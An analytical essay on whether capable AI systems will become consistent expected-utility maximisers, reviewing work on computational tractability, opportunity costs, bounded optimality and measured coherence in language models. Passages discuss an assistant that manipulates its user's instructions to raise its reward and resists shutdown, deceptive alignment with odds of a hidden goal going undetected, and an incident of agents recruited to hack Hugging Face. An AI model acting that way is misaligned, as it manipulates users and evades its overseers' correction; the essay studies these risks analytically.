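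The theorems have been stable for several years. *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020) contains an early version about an insurance company deciding which contracts to accept, with a greedy rule that guaranteed one half. Theorem 4 is the same in the 2021 paper and in Camara's dissertation, *Complexity in Economic Theory* (2022), and he makes the same claims in the abstract of his 2024 talk. His website lists the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*.

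The emphasis on worst cases is a more serious limitation. Suppose an investor faces 100 bets, each on a separate fair coin, and for each bet can choose between £1 if the coin lands heads and a certain 45p. A risk-neutral investor chooses the coin every time. With a single bet this would be a mistake, giving an expected objective of 0.5 instead of 0.67. With 100 bets the wins and losses mostly cancel out, and the investor gets 7.06 instead of 6.71, which is the best possible result. The die was so damaging because all the bets that depended on it paid out together. If a system's risks are mostly independent, a consistent and tractable rule may work very well.

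Camara replies to this objection. A method might find the best option within a minute in 99% of cases but need a year for the rest. An agent could run it for a minute and, if it hadn't finished, choose an acceptable option. That may be reasonable, but it isn't maximising expected utility, which requires the best choice every time. He concludes that anyone who dislikes worst-case analysis should relax the definition of rationality rather than the definition of tractability.

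This is right about strict maximisation, but less helpful for predicting what developers will build, since they mostly need good results in the situations a system meets. How much a system would lose by satisfying the axioms depends on how often its risks coincide, and in some ordinary businesses they often do. If an insurer covered a thousand houses in one dry valley and judged each policy separately, a single fire could ruin it.

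The system's objective matters as much as the options it faces. Theorem 4 doesn't apply when the objective is a simple sum. The chess machine that values each win equally can treat its games separately at no loss, provided they don't affect one another. The conflict arises for goals with diminishing returns, where the tenth unit of something is worth less than the first. Developers may well prefer such goals because they give a system less reason to pursue any one thing without limit.

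An observer also could not easily catch a system breaking the axioms for this reason. A machine can store the best answers for any finite list of menus, so it could match an exact maximiser on every test in a fixed set and choose differently elsewhere. Camara contrasts his results with a 2011 proof by Echenique, Golovin and Wierman about shoppers with fixed budgets and no uncertainty. They showed that if a finite record of purchases fits some utility function, it also fits one that is tractable to maximise.

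## Opportunity cost, inflexible preferences and the design of successor systems

Some of the drawbacks of maximising expected utility would remain even if computation were unlimited. Developers would still have to spend effort making a system's preferences consistent that they could have spent teaching it something else. The system might lose flexibility that its users want. An AI system that trains other AI systems might also have reason not to make them more consistent than it is.

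### Better uses of the same effort

Bales gives the example of the stock market, where even a perfectly consistent AI system can lose money to investors who know more. The effort spent making its preferences satisfy the axioms could have gone into improving its reasoning about finance instead. That lost improvement is an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same effort.

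Suppose a system manages £10 million, and a month of work on its forecasts would raise its returns by 0.1 percentage points, or £10,000 a year. A second month would add £5,000 and a third £2,500. If immunity to money pumps takes a month to achieve and is worth £3,000 a year, as estimated earlier, the developer should spend two months on forecasting before starting on consistency.

Bales concedes that this opportunity cost might disappear if there were enough optimisation pressure to produce every worthwhile improvement, though he doubts there will be. In the example it disappears by the third month. But work on consistency has diminishing returns too. The first week might remove the money pumps that a short search can find, and in the supermarket records a short search found nearly every inconsistent household. Work in the remaining weeks might then prevent losses of only a few pounds, and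 the developer will usually have something better to do. If AI systems take over the work, consistency will become easier to improve, but so will forecasting, so the order of priority may not change much.

The opportunity cost is smaller if the same work improves both consistency and skill. For example, the agent that thinks rain is 60% likely and no rain 50% likely can become more accurate by making its credences consistent. A standard measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared gaps between the agent's credences and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The agent scores 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 if it rains and 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61 if it doesn't. Lowering both credences by 0.05 makes them add up to 1 and reduces the scores to 0.405 and 0.605, so accuracy improves whether or not it rains. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, by the philosopher David Thorstad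 (2024), cites proofs that, on a range of plausible measures, moving inconsistent credences to the nearest consistent ones always improves accuracy.

But the improvement is only 0.005. If the agent learned to read a weather map and gave rain a 90% chance before a wet day, its score would fall to 0.02.

Consistency is also a poor guide to who knows most. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) describes a study of 125 academics, nearly all economists, and their beliefs about screening for prostate cancer. The consistency of their beliefs had zero correlation with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In another experiment, with more than 800 participants, those who violated expected utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average than those who didn't, even after the researchers controlled for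 attitudes to risk. A developer with a limited budget would therefore have little reason to work on consistency first, although neither result shows that inconsistency helps.

### More distinctions, more possible conflicts

Making a system consistent may take more work as the system becomes more capable. Bales suggests that a more intelligent agent will typically have a more detailed picture of the world and preferences that respond to those details. This helps it cope with a complicated world, but it also gives the agent more preferences that can conflict and makes the conflicts harder to notice. The number of sets of three options that could form a preference cycle rises from 120 with ten options to about 166 million with a thousand.

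Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who wrote in 2013 about why humans are sometimes less rational than other animals. People violate the axioms, while many animals at least roughly satisfy them. Stanovich's explanation, which Thorstad adopts, is that people represent and process information in more complex ways, so they have more opportunities to react differently to similar situations.

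Some of this apparent irrationality depends on how an observer describes the options. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. An animal that cared only about apples would take one in either case. The guest's choices look inconsistent to an observer who records only "apple" and "no apple", but not to one who knows that taking the last apple is impolite.

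Animals can also appear to have cyclic preferences when they are making their best choices. Arkes and colleagues describe a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer in which an animal has to forage to survive the winter. It uses one unit of energy in each period, can store up to 40, and starves if it runs out. Each patch where it can forage yields either two units or nothing. Patch A yields food half the time and is safe. Patch B yields food 55% of the time and patch C 75% of the time, but each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal attack. When the animal has between 15 and 38 units in reserve, its best choices are B over A, C over B, and A over C.

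This is probably because C restores energy so quickly that an animal with access to it can stay safely at A until its reserves run low. An animal with only B to fall back on has to start rebuilding its reserves much sooner. A fixed ranking of the three patches would make the animal's choices look more consistent but make it more likely to die. The animal is maximising its chance of survival throughout, so the harm comes from requiring consistency over patches and isn't evidence against maximising expected utility.

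The comparison between humans and animals is weak evidence about AI for other reasons too. Arkes and colleagues note that some animals reverse their choice between two options when a third appears, as people do. Observers may also be judging different species under different conditions. *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 essay by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, argues that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. A commenter replied that more intelligent agents operate in a wider range of environments, so their behaviour varies more, and observers may mistake this variation for incoherence.

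### When a better method is less consistent

Thorstad himself argues that people with limited time and attention often have to choose between methods that give good decisions and methods that give consistent ones. This doesn't contradict the proofs about credences, which compare finished beliefs rather than ways of reaching them. One of his examples is a buyer choosing between three cars.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
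|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheapest car, and considers safety only if the prices are equal, has transitive preferences but will accept a much more dangerous car to save a dollar. A more sensible buyer might take the safer car when the prices differ by less than $1,000, and the cheaper car otherwise. This buyer prefers A to B and B to C, because in both cases the prices are close and the first car is safer. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so the buyer also prefers C to A, which makes the preferences cyclic.

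A third method avoids both faults. If the buyer values each star at $500 and subtracts the total from the price, the adjusted prices of A, B and C are $17,000, $17,350 and $17,300. The buyer then prefers A to C and C to B, with no cycle. People may find it hard to weigh every feature of every car this way, but a computer that has the figures can do it instantly.

In another of Thorstad's examples, a shopper carefully compares muesli and granola on the first visit and chooses the muesli. The shopper then buys it out of habit until the next review, while the boxes shrink and the price rises. After the review, the shopper switches to granola, although neither cereal has changed since the previous week. Someone who decided every week on quality alone would be more consistent but would keep buying the muesli despite the smaller boxes and higher price. An AI system that thinks for a long time about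 some requests and answers others quickly could be inconsistent in the same way as the first shopper.

With free computation, the system could compare the cereals properly every week. Thorstad's trade-off therefore matters less as computation gets cheaper, and he acknowledges in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2022) that his arguments depend on the agent's limits. But information would still have a cost, because someone has to crash a car to find out how safe it is. Even a very fast system may therefore have to decide with more information at some times than at others.

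### Consistency within a single job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give reasons for limiting consistency that don't depend on how much computation consistency requires. One is that people often haven't settled how to weigh their own values against each other. For example, someone may have no preference yet between two careers. An AI system with complete preferences over that person's future would rank the careers anyway, and might steer the person towards the one it ranked higher. A more faithful assistant would leave the careers unranked until the person had ranked them.

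Their other reason is safety. Researchers have shown that, for many different goals, expected utility maximisers would seek power over their surroundings if the goal has no time limit. They would also avoid being shut down if they knew that people could shut them down. A tool is less worrying because it does a particular job in a particular place. Within that job, people are usually willing to trade one value off against another, so a utility function can describe what they want without comparing the job with everything else in their lives.

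Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most existing AI systems were tools of this kind. A theorem prover, for example, stops when it finds an answer or runs out of time, and has no representation of a world in which it could do anything else. But they noted that companies want assistants that work across many jobs and understand enough about the world to represent themselves and their users.

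A tempting way to keep such an assistant tool-like is to give it a reward R(*s*, *c*) that depends on the state of the world, *s*, and the context, *c*, such as its user's current instruction. Changing the instruction then changes the goal. But if the assistant cares about its total reward, its utility over time is

U = Σ R(*s*ₜ, *c*ₜ), summing over every moment *t*

If an assistant has a single utility function covering every context, it can increase its utility by changing the context. Suppose it gets 10 points for an hour of proofreading and two for an hour of legal research, which it does less well. If its user wants four hours of each, it will score 48. If it instead spends an hour persuading the user that the research can wait, scoring nothing for that hour, it can then proofread for seven hours and score 70. It follows its instructions throughout, but it has influenced what they are.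 It also has reason to avoid being shut down, since that would put it in a context where it never gets another point.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the assistant rank two possible histories only if they contain the same contexts, starting at the same times. It could then prefer a good day of proofreading to a bad one, but would have no preference between a day of proofreading and a day of research. This adapts Thornley's idea of using incomplete preferences to build systems that people can shut down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit it is unclear how to engineer such preferences at scale. They also accept that a fully consistent system might be made safe in some other way, perhaps by balancing the rewards across contexts or keeping the system uncertain about what it should maximise. Their proposal removes the assistant's motive for changing its instructions but gives it no motive to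 leave them alone, so it might still change them by accident.

Designers may want limited consistency for these reasons, but pressure for capability could produce a different kind of system. An assistant that talks its user out of difficult tasks may complete more tasks and get better ratings, and training on those measures would favour it. A company might also want one assistant to run a whole office and decide how much time each job deserves, which requires comparing the jobs. Customers who noticed the manipulation might go elsewhere, but someone who has been steered towards a career may never find out. Unlike wasted money, the harm that concerns Zhi-Xuan and colleagues will influence which systems get built only if developers or customers notice it and care.

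### A successor its maker would regret

The remaining cost Bales discusses arises when one AI system designs another. He is unsure whether AI systems would rewrite themselves to remove inconsistencies, as early writers on the subject expected. He instead imagines a system that changes the algorithms or data used to train its successor.

Suppose the maker prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. Suppose it lacks the last and prefers A to C. If the successor has C, it will pay £1 to swap it for A. The maker prefers C to A, so it sees the successor paying £1 to make things worse. If the maker would have paid £1 to change A into C, it counts the successor's swap as a loss of at least £2. The successor will also refuse free offers to exchange A for C, which the maker would have accepted.

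Changing a different preference only changes which pair of options the maker and the successor disagree about. The successor could be indifferent between all three options, which also satisfies the axioms. It would then never pay for a swap, whether the maker likes or dislikes it.

Bales notes that the example assumes the maker cares about outcomes regardless of who brings them about. A trading system that cares only about its own account has no reason to care what its successor buys, but the problem could arise for a system designed to reduce pollution, which would presumably care about the pollution its successor causes.

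Even a maker of that kind has conflicting grounds for judging its successor. It would have paid £1 to swap C for B and another £1 to swap B for A, and the successor has gone from C to A for half that total. The purchase is a bargain if the maker compares C with A through B, but a loss if it compares them directly. Bales uses the direct comparison, which is reasonable on his behavioural definition of preference, because the maker would choose C if offered both. But the maker has to choose between successors, and its preferences between A, B and C don't determine how it will do that.

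### Whether an inconsistent agent would repair itself

A defender of the forecast can reply that a maker who wants more money has a better reason to remove the cycle than to preserve it, because a successor with the same cycle would be open to a money pump of three £1 swaps.

This is a good reply if the maker compares whole sequences of trades, because A is clearly better than A less £3. A maker that judges each trade separately will approve all three and find nothing to fix. Even a maker that compares sequences could leave the cycle in place and train the successor to follow Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The successor would pay £1 to swap A for C, then refuse to swap C for B, because it prefers A, which it has already given up, to B. It would miss one swap it wanted, but it would keep the maker's preference for C over A and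 couldn't be led back to A at a loss.

If the maker must either keep the cycle without such a safeguard or remove it, the better choice depends on what the successor will encounter. Each trip round the cycle costs £3. Judged by the maker's direct comparison of A and C, a consistent successor loses at least £2 each time it pays £1 to swap C for A. If the maker expects one trip round the cycle and ten offers of A for C, keeping the cycle costs £3 and removing it costs at least £20. If the maker expects a persistent adversary and few ordinary offers, removing the cycle is better.

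Experiments suggest that people often correct inconsistent preferences that cost them money. Some people choose lottery ticket A over ticket B but put a higher price on B, which is known as a preference reversal. If someone values A at $3 and B at $5, a trader can sell them B for $5, swap it for A, which they prefer, and buy A back for $3, making $2. Arkes and colleagues searched 1,036 articles and found only four that tested whether such reversals cost people money. In one of these studies, the share of reversals fell from 33% to about half that after three rounds of such trading, and to below 5% after nine. In another, one group's reversals fell from 55 to one after three transactions.

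When no trader exploits the reversals, the results are more mixed. Repetition and real money reduced reversals in several experiments, but one study that used real money found no decline over six rounds. Arkes and colleagues searched 107 articles for evidence that anyone had been continually exploited because of cyclic preferences, and found none. They point out that this doesn't show there are no such costs, since hardly anyone has looked for them.

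An agent that can trace a repeated loss to its cause therefore has a practical reason to become more consistent, at least in the choices that led to it. The people in the trading experiments faced the same kind of choice again soon after losing money on it. An AI system training a successor may have to wait much longer to see a disappointing result, and then work out which of millions of preferences caused it.

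## How much consistency it pays a system to acquire

Maximising expected utility takes computation and development time and reduces flexibility, but a defender of the forecast can reply that a good maximiser would already have allowed for these drawbacks. Thinking uses time and electricity that could have gone to something else, so an agent that really maximises expected utility will stop thinking when another minute would use up more value than it gained. On this view, the drawbacks of maximising can never outweigh the benefits, because a good maximiser switches to a less demanding way of choosing whenever that would do better.

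### Counting the cost of thinking

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early version of this idea in 1971, which Russell and Subramanian quote in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Good distinguished ordinary, "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II chess player with a minute for each move would do whichever minute of analysis led to the best move.

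Good seems to have applied this to each decision separately. Russell and Subramanian apply it once, to the choice of a program. For a given machine *M*, the best program is

*l*\* = the *l* in L(*M*) with the highest Σ p(*E*) · V(*l*, *M*, *E*), summing over every environment *E*

L(*M*) is the set of programs the machine can run, and p(*E*) is the probability that it will be in environment *E*. V(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the utility of everything that happens if it runs program *l* there. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program with the highest expected utility. The formula needs no separate term for time spent thinking, because V already includes whatever happens while the program computes. For example, a chess program that searched every line of play to the end would have a low V because it would run out of time and lose, even though the moves it was computing would be perfect.

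A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many different programs, so at least one of them must have the highest expected score at chess under tournament rules. Eight megabytes allows about 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs, few of which play legal chess.

In a smaller example, a machine has three procedures for choosing an act. They take two, five and seven seconds, and their answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine must act after exactly six seconds, it should run the five-second procedure. Suppose instead that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The seven-second procedure then has a 30% chance of finishing, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the two-second procedure and then the five-second one is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No other sequence beats that, so the machine can do best without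 running the seven-second procedure, even though that procedure gives the most valuable answer.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, use the same idea to explain how people think. For a single decision, they look for the rule of thumb with the highest value of

E[utility of the result] − E[cost of using the rule]

Maximising expected utility takes time and attention that could be used for other things. Someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from may take the second without looking at the other five, because it pays at least $5.50 whatever happens. One of those five may be better, but finding out would take effort.

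### What the reply gives up

This is a good account of how to design a system, but using it to defend the forecast means conceding a lot, because the forecast was about a system's own choices. In Russell and Subramanian's formula, the utility function is the designer's, and the program need not contain it or choose consistently according to it.

Suppose a system has to get someone across a river each day. The bridge is open half the time, the ferry runs only when the bridge is closed, and the train uses a tunnel. The options have these values:

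| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 5 | 5 |
| Bus | 6.5 | 0 |
| Ferry | 0 | 8 |

Checking whether the bridge is open subtracts 1 from the trip's value. If only the train and the bus are available, checking gives an expected value of 0.5 × 6.5 + 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 4.75, which is less than the 5 from taking the train, so the system never checks and always takes the train. If the ferry is also available, checking gives 0.5 × 6.5 + 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 6.25, so the system checks every day and takes the bus half the time, even though the train is still available and it never chose the bus over the train before.

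No fixed ranking of train, bus and ferry explains this. Indifference between the train and the bus doesn't explain it either, since a penny off the bus fare wouldn't have changed the earlier choices. Lieder and Griffiths mention a model of limited attention in which adding an option can also make people more likely to choose one they already had.

An observer who knows about the checking and the resources it uses can still describe the system as maximising expected utility. But those resources depend on the machine, so the observer needs to know details of the machine before predicting what the system will choose. Russell and Subramanian expected the details of the best designs to be "rather arcane". Camara's trilemma is a more extreme case, because in it every fast program that satisfies the axioms can do far worse than one that violates them.

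More computing power narrows the gap between a system's choices and the perfect ones on any fixed task. Russell and Subramanian accept that a powerful enough machine could compute the perfect choice. But people tend to give better machines harder tasks. In a packing problem, each extra item doubles the number of possible selections, so a machine a thousand times faster can check them all for only about ten more items.

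### Deciding how long to decide

Good's version also leads to a regress. Suppose a chess program has time to examine up to 20 positions before it moves. The order matters because the clock may run out, but there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and finding the best one would take far longer than examining all 20 positions. The program could first work out how long to spend choosing an order, but that calculation also takes time, and so does deciding how long to spend on it. If the program had to justify the time spent at every level before starting, it would never examine a position.

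Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having the designer choose the program before it runs. If "look four moves ahead" does best on average, the best program contains that rule and uses no time computing whether to apply it. Lieder and Griffiths similarly say that evolution, childhood and experience have already given people good rules for most decisions, so nobody has to find one while deciding.

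This leaves the problem to whoever or whatever chooses the program, which also has limited resources. Lieder and Griffiths accept that even a mind that uses its resources well may need rules of thumb for choosing its rules of thumb. For an AI system, training does most of the choosing, and the proof by Rich and colleagues implies that no training method can reliably find good, quick decision-makers in every environment where they exist. The claim that the drawbacks of maximising never outweigh its benefits is therefore true of a program that developers may never find.

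Systems may still get close to optimal. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that runs the best procedure for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and gives its best answer so far when the deadline arrives. In their example, this program, run on a machine four times as fast, does at least as well as one built for the actual pattern of deadlines and run on the original machine. The developer pays for more computing but doesn't need to know the deadlines in advance. So although the regress is a reason to doubt that systems will be exactly optimal, it gives little reason to doubt that they will be capable.

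### A toy model

Nobody has measured how the costs and benefits of consistency change as a system acquires more of it. A toy model with invented numbers and curve shapes still shows what the best level of consistency depends on.

Let *c* be the system's consistency, from 0, where it has no useful consistency, to 1, where it satisfies the axioms in every possible choice. Let the benefit be 100(2*c* − *c*²), which rises from 0 to 100 at a decreasing rate, as it would if developers removed the most harmful inconsistencies first. Let the cost be *K* · *c*/(1 − *c*), where *K* scales the cost. The cost is *K* at *c* = 0.5, 9*K* at 0.9 and 99*K* at 0.99.

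It pays to add consistency until the next small increase costs as much as it brings. An increase brings benefit at a rate of 200(1 − *c*) and adds cost at a rate of *K*/(1 − *c*)². These are equal when

(1 − *c*)³ = *K*/200

| *K* | Best *c* | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 99 | 1.8 | 97.2 |
| 0.0002 | 0.99 | 99.99 | 0.02 | 99.97 |

At *K* = 25, a developer who raised *c* to 0.9 would gain 99 at a cost of 225. That is 126 worse than doing nothing about consistency, and 176 worse than stopping at 0.5. At *K* = 200 or more, no amount of consistency is worth acquiring.

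Because of the cube, the best level of consistency responds slowly to changes in *K*. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 requires *K* to fall by a factor of a thousand. The best level also responds slowly to changes in the benefit. In the earlier estimate, AI adversaries made protection 27 times as valuable. If all the benefits of consistency became 27 times as valuable, the best level at *K* = 25 would rise from 0.5 to about 0.83.

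The best *c* never reaches 1 because the model makes the cost of full consistency infinite. That assumption is fair for a system that has to solve packing problems of any size quickly, but poor for one that only has to rank three kinds of fruit. If the cost is simply *K* · *c*, full consistency costs 25 at *K* = 25, and the best level rises to 0.875. It is still below 1 because the benefit curve is flat at the top, so the last improvements in consistency add almost no benefit.

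In this case, however, stopping short of full consistency makes very little difference. The net gain is 76.6 at the best level and 75 at full consistency, so strict maximisation would be the better choice if closing the last gap brought an extra reward of more than about 1.6. Closing it could be worth that much if an adversary would otherwise find and exploit the gap, or if a developer found it easier to build in one utility function than to leave an eighth of the work undone. Strict maximisation is therefore plausible in small, well-defined jobs, but much less plausible across everything a general system might do.

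### How consistent optimised systems might look

Many people who expect AI systems to become consistent predict a *c* below 1. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, says that competition may select for agents that are well modelled as maximising an objective, but calls this picture's assumption of unlimited computing a serious drawback. Yudkowsky predicted that sufficiently optimised systems would look consistent to humans, who are less capable than those systems.

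Yudkowsky's essay on Arbital gives an example of an inconsistency that might survive. Suppose someone asks a system how likely a mathematical claim is, and it answers 30%. They then ask how likely it is that the claim and a certain helpful lemma are both true. The system now sees how the lemma could lead to a proof, and answers 60%. The answers conflict, because the claim must be at least as likely as the claim and the lemma together, although the system never held both answers at once. Yudkowsky also allows for inconsistencies too harmless to be worth removing, and for systems that became powerful through sheer computing power, with little optimisation of their design.

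He argues that a more capable system can easily remove anything people can easily foresee. But some inconsistencies may be hard to remove even when they are easy to foresee. Economists have known about the Allais paradox since the 1950s, and people still make the inconsistent choices it describes. His prediction also covers only the inconsistencies that people can foresee, so a system might still be vulnerable to another AI system that can foresee more.

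Wei Dai, a computer engineer whom Bales cites, gave three ways the prediction could be false. One is that training can't cover every situation, so a system may choose inconsistently in a new one. Very broad training might produce a system that explicitly maximises expected utility everywhere, but its developers could then be badly wrong about what it would value in unfamiliar situations.

Developers might also design systems to use little computing power, perhaps for safety, and such systems would keep any inconsistency that wasn't worth the computing power needed to remove it. In the toy model, these developers are choosing a high *K*. As computing gets cheaper, though, the first developer to stop economising on it would gain a large advantage.

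Third, developers may not want a consistent system because they don't know which one to build. A developer unsure which of two moral theories is right might have the system pick one at random for each decision. The system could then fund a project one day and cancel it the next. It might not stay that way, because while acting on one theory it could permanently change itself in that theory's favour.

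In an essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace makes the weaker claim that inconsistency creates a force for change. One of her examples is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than they had at $5. The assistant or its makers might correct the inconsistency, or customers might switch to a better assistant.

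Grace doesn't claim to know how strong these forces are. She points out that they haven't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, but adds that computers have quickly done other things that took evolution that long. The toy model suggests that the force can also reverse. At *K* = 25 and *c* = 0.2, the gain from a small increase in consistency is about four times the loss. At *c* = 0.8, the loss is over 15 times the gain, so developers would do better to give up some consistency.

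Bales's fallback position is close to these views. He suggests that optimisation will push AGI closer to maximising expected utility, mostly in common or risky situations, but he leaves open how close it will get. In a world of humans, this might make AGI immune to the kinds of exploitation that humans can carry out.

Bales and Yudkowsky differ mainly over rare situations where a lot is at stake but nobody is trying to exploit the system. For example, a system planning the evacuation of a flooded city might spend £1 million per life saved on one road and £10 million on another. An engineer could foresee this mistake, so Yudkowsky's argument implies that a sufficiently optimised system wouldn't make it. Bales's version of the argument gives little reason to expect this, because floods are rare and no adversary profits from them. Bales's seems the safer conclusion here, since somebody, or the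 system itself, would have to look for the mistake before the flood, and they might not look even if they could find it.

### Boards and democracies

Bales also has some evidence about what strong selection leaves in place, though he calls the argument "handwavey". Companies compete fiercely, and many of their boards decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
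|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Suppose a board of three directors decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's preferences are transitive, but the board's are cyclic. A democracy's preferences can also be cyclic over time, if one government prefers X to Y, the next prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. Cyclic preferences make boards and democracies exploitable, yet both survive in competitive surroundings. Bales infers that being exploitable does them little harm, or that voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

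Part of the explanation may be that boards seldom have cyclic preferences. Three directors can rank three plans in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle, so random rankings would produce one less than 6% of the time. Directors who all want the company to make money will agree more often than random rankings would. Boards are therefore better evidence that a system can survive selection when its preferences could become cyclic than that it can survive repeated losses. This still supports Bales, because a strict maximiser could not have cyclic preferences at all.

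When a cycle occurs, it can do harm even without a money pump. If the board votes on X against Y and then on the winner against Z, it ends up with Z, but if it starts with Y against Z, it ends up with X. A chair who controls the agenda can therefore get any of the three plans by leaving it until last. Changes of leadership also waste effort. Grace imagines a company that goes through three chief executives with different views, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its main business the next. Voters may gladly accept such waste in exchange for the power to remove a bad government, so the survival of democracies doesn't prove that the waste is small.

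That advantage doesn't carry over to a single AI system, which has no shareholders or citizens to protect from each other. Selection between countries is also slow, because there are only about 200 of them and they rarely disappear. The analogy works better for AI systems that use voting, such as a group of agents that settles disagreements by majority, or a model that makes several attempts at a problem and gives the most common answer. Such systems could have cyclic preferences for the same reason as the board. Because selection acts on whole systems, developers would keep the voting, along with the inconsistency it causes, if it improved the results overall.

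### Goals without strict maximisation

Many people worry about the forecast because they expect maximisers to pursue their goals relentlessly. Bales suggests that it may be more useful to ask whether AGI will be goal-directed in some broad sense, and which goals it will have. A system can be goal-directed in that sense while falling well short of strict maximisation. If 95% of its choices advance a goal, and each of the other 5% undoes as much as one of those choices achieves, it still makes 90% of the progress of a perfectly consistent system. Grace expects that more consistent systems will usually pursue their goals more forcefully, because they waste less. On these figures, full consistency would make an already formidable system a ninth more forceful.

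Training is also a more direct source of goals than the threat of money pumps. Levine points out that the main technique for training AI agents scores their actions with a numerical reward, which gives training an explicit objective. The trained agent often doesn't adopt that objective, so Levine's point is stronger evidence that agents will have goals than it is of what those goals will be.

As an example from current systems, Levine cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Another AI agent had given them the goal. The incident is no evidence about whether the agents satisfied the independence axiom, but it was a serious problem for the people running the site either way.

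Levine also describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that applies to agents that perform well but imperfectly. A thermostat that keeps a room warm by controlling a heater will chill the room if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead. Richens and Everitt considered agents that are told about such changes and still do nearly as well as possible after each one. They proved that, in almost all cases of the kind they studied, one can recover an approximate model of cause and effect from the agent's choices. The model's error shrinks to zero as the agent's performance approaches the best possible. Approximate competence can therefore be enough for approximate predictions, at least about what an agent's behaviour implies about its surroundings.

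Some forecasts depend on AI systems being highly consistent. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that two standard worries would need rethinking without the assumption of strong consistency. One is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as money or computing power. According to the essay, this may still appear in less consistent systems, though perhaps in very different forms. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a system hides its real goal during training and acts on it later. This seems to require a system consistent enough to resist changes to its goal.

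The difference between the two worries is plausible. A system that seeks resources on most days will accumulate them, but it will probably get caught if it doesn't hide its goal every day. If it gave itself away in one conversation in a thousand, independently each time, its chance of getting through 10,000 conversations without a slip would be about 1 in 22,000. Its developers might miss some slips, which would improve its chance of going undetected. It would also have to keep the same goal in situations unlike any it met in training, where Bales's weakened claim gives the least reason to expect consistency.

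## Measured consistency in current AI models

Researchers have begun to measure whether language models become more coherent as they become more capable. They use "coherence" for two properties, so their results can seem to conflict when they don't. One is consistency with the axioms, which is what Bales and his opponents disagree about. The other is repeatability, meaning that a model produces the same result when it repeats a task.

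A system can give the same answers every time without satisfying the axioms of expected utility (EU) theory, and vice versa. An agent with cyclic preferences violates the axioms even if its answers never change. An EU maximiser that is indifferent between tea and coffee may choose tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday without violating any axiom.

### From forced choices to a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or global poverty falling by 10%. In each prompt, they gave the model two of these, labelled A and B, and told it to reply with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. In most experiments they repeated each prompt ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to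 cancel out any habit of picking a particular letter.

This gives a frequency for each pair. A model might choose the kayak over a horse 69% of the time, for example. To turn the frequencies into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next around an average, following a bell curve. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

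Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² measures how much its utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(0.5) is 69% and Φ(2) is 98%. If the kayak has an average utility of 1, the horse has 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.5), which matches the 69%. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted frequencies are as close as possible to the real ones. It then uses the fitted values to predict the model's choices between pairs that were left out of the fitting. If the predictions are accurate, the model chooses like an agent with a utility function and some random noise.

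The predictions were better for larger models, and cycles were rarer. In the largest models, cycles occurred in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. A model answering at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because the three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles.

This is a large improvement, but still some way from strict maximisation. There are about 20.7 million ways to pick three outcomes from 500, so a rate of 0.5% would leave about 100,000 cycles, and a trader needs only one to exploit the model. Many of the sets are also easy to rank consistently. For example, an asteroid that devastates the Earth can't be part of a cycle if the model always ranks it last. The rate of cycles among outcomes of similar value would be a better measure of how exploitable a model is.

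To test the expected utility property, Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of each gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, with the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap was smaller for more capable models, including when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the weighted average of the utilities of particular candidates winning.

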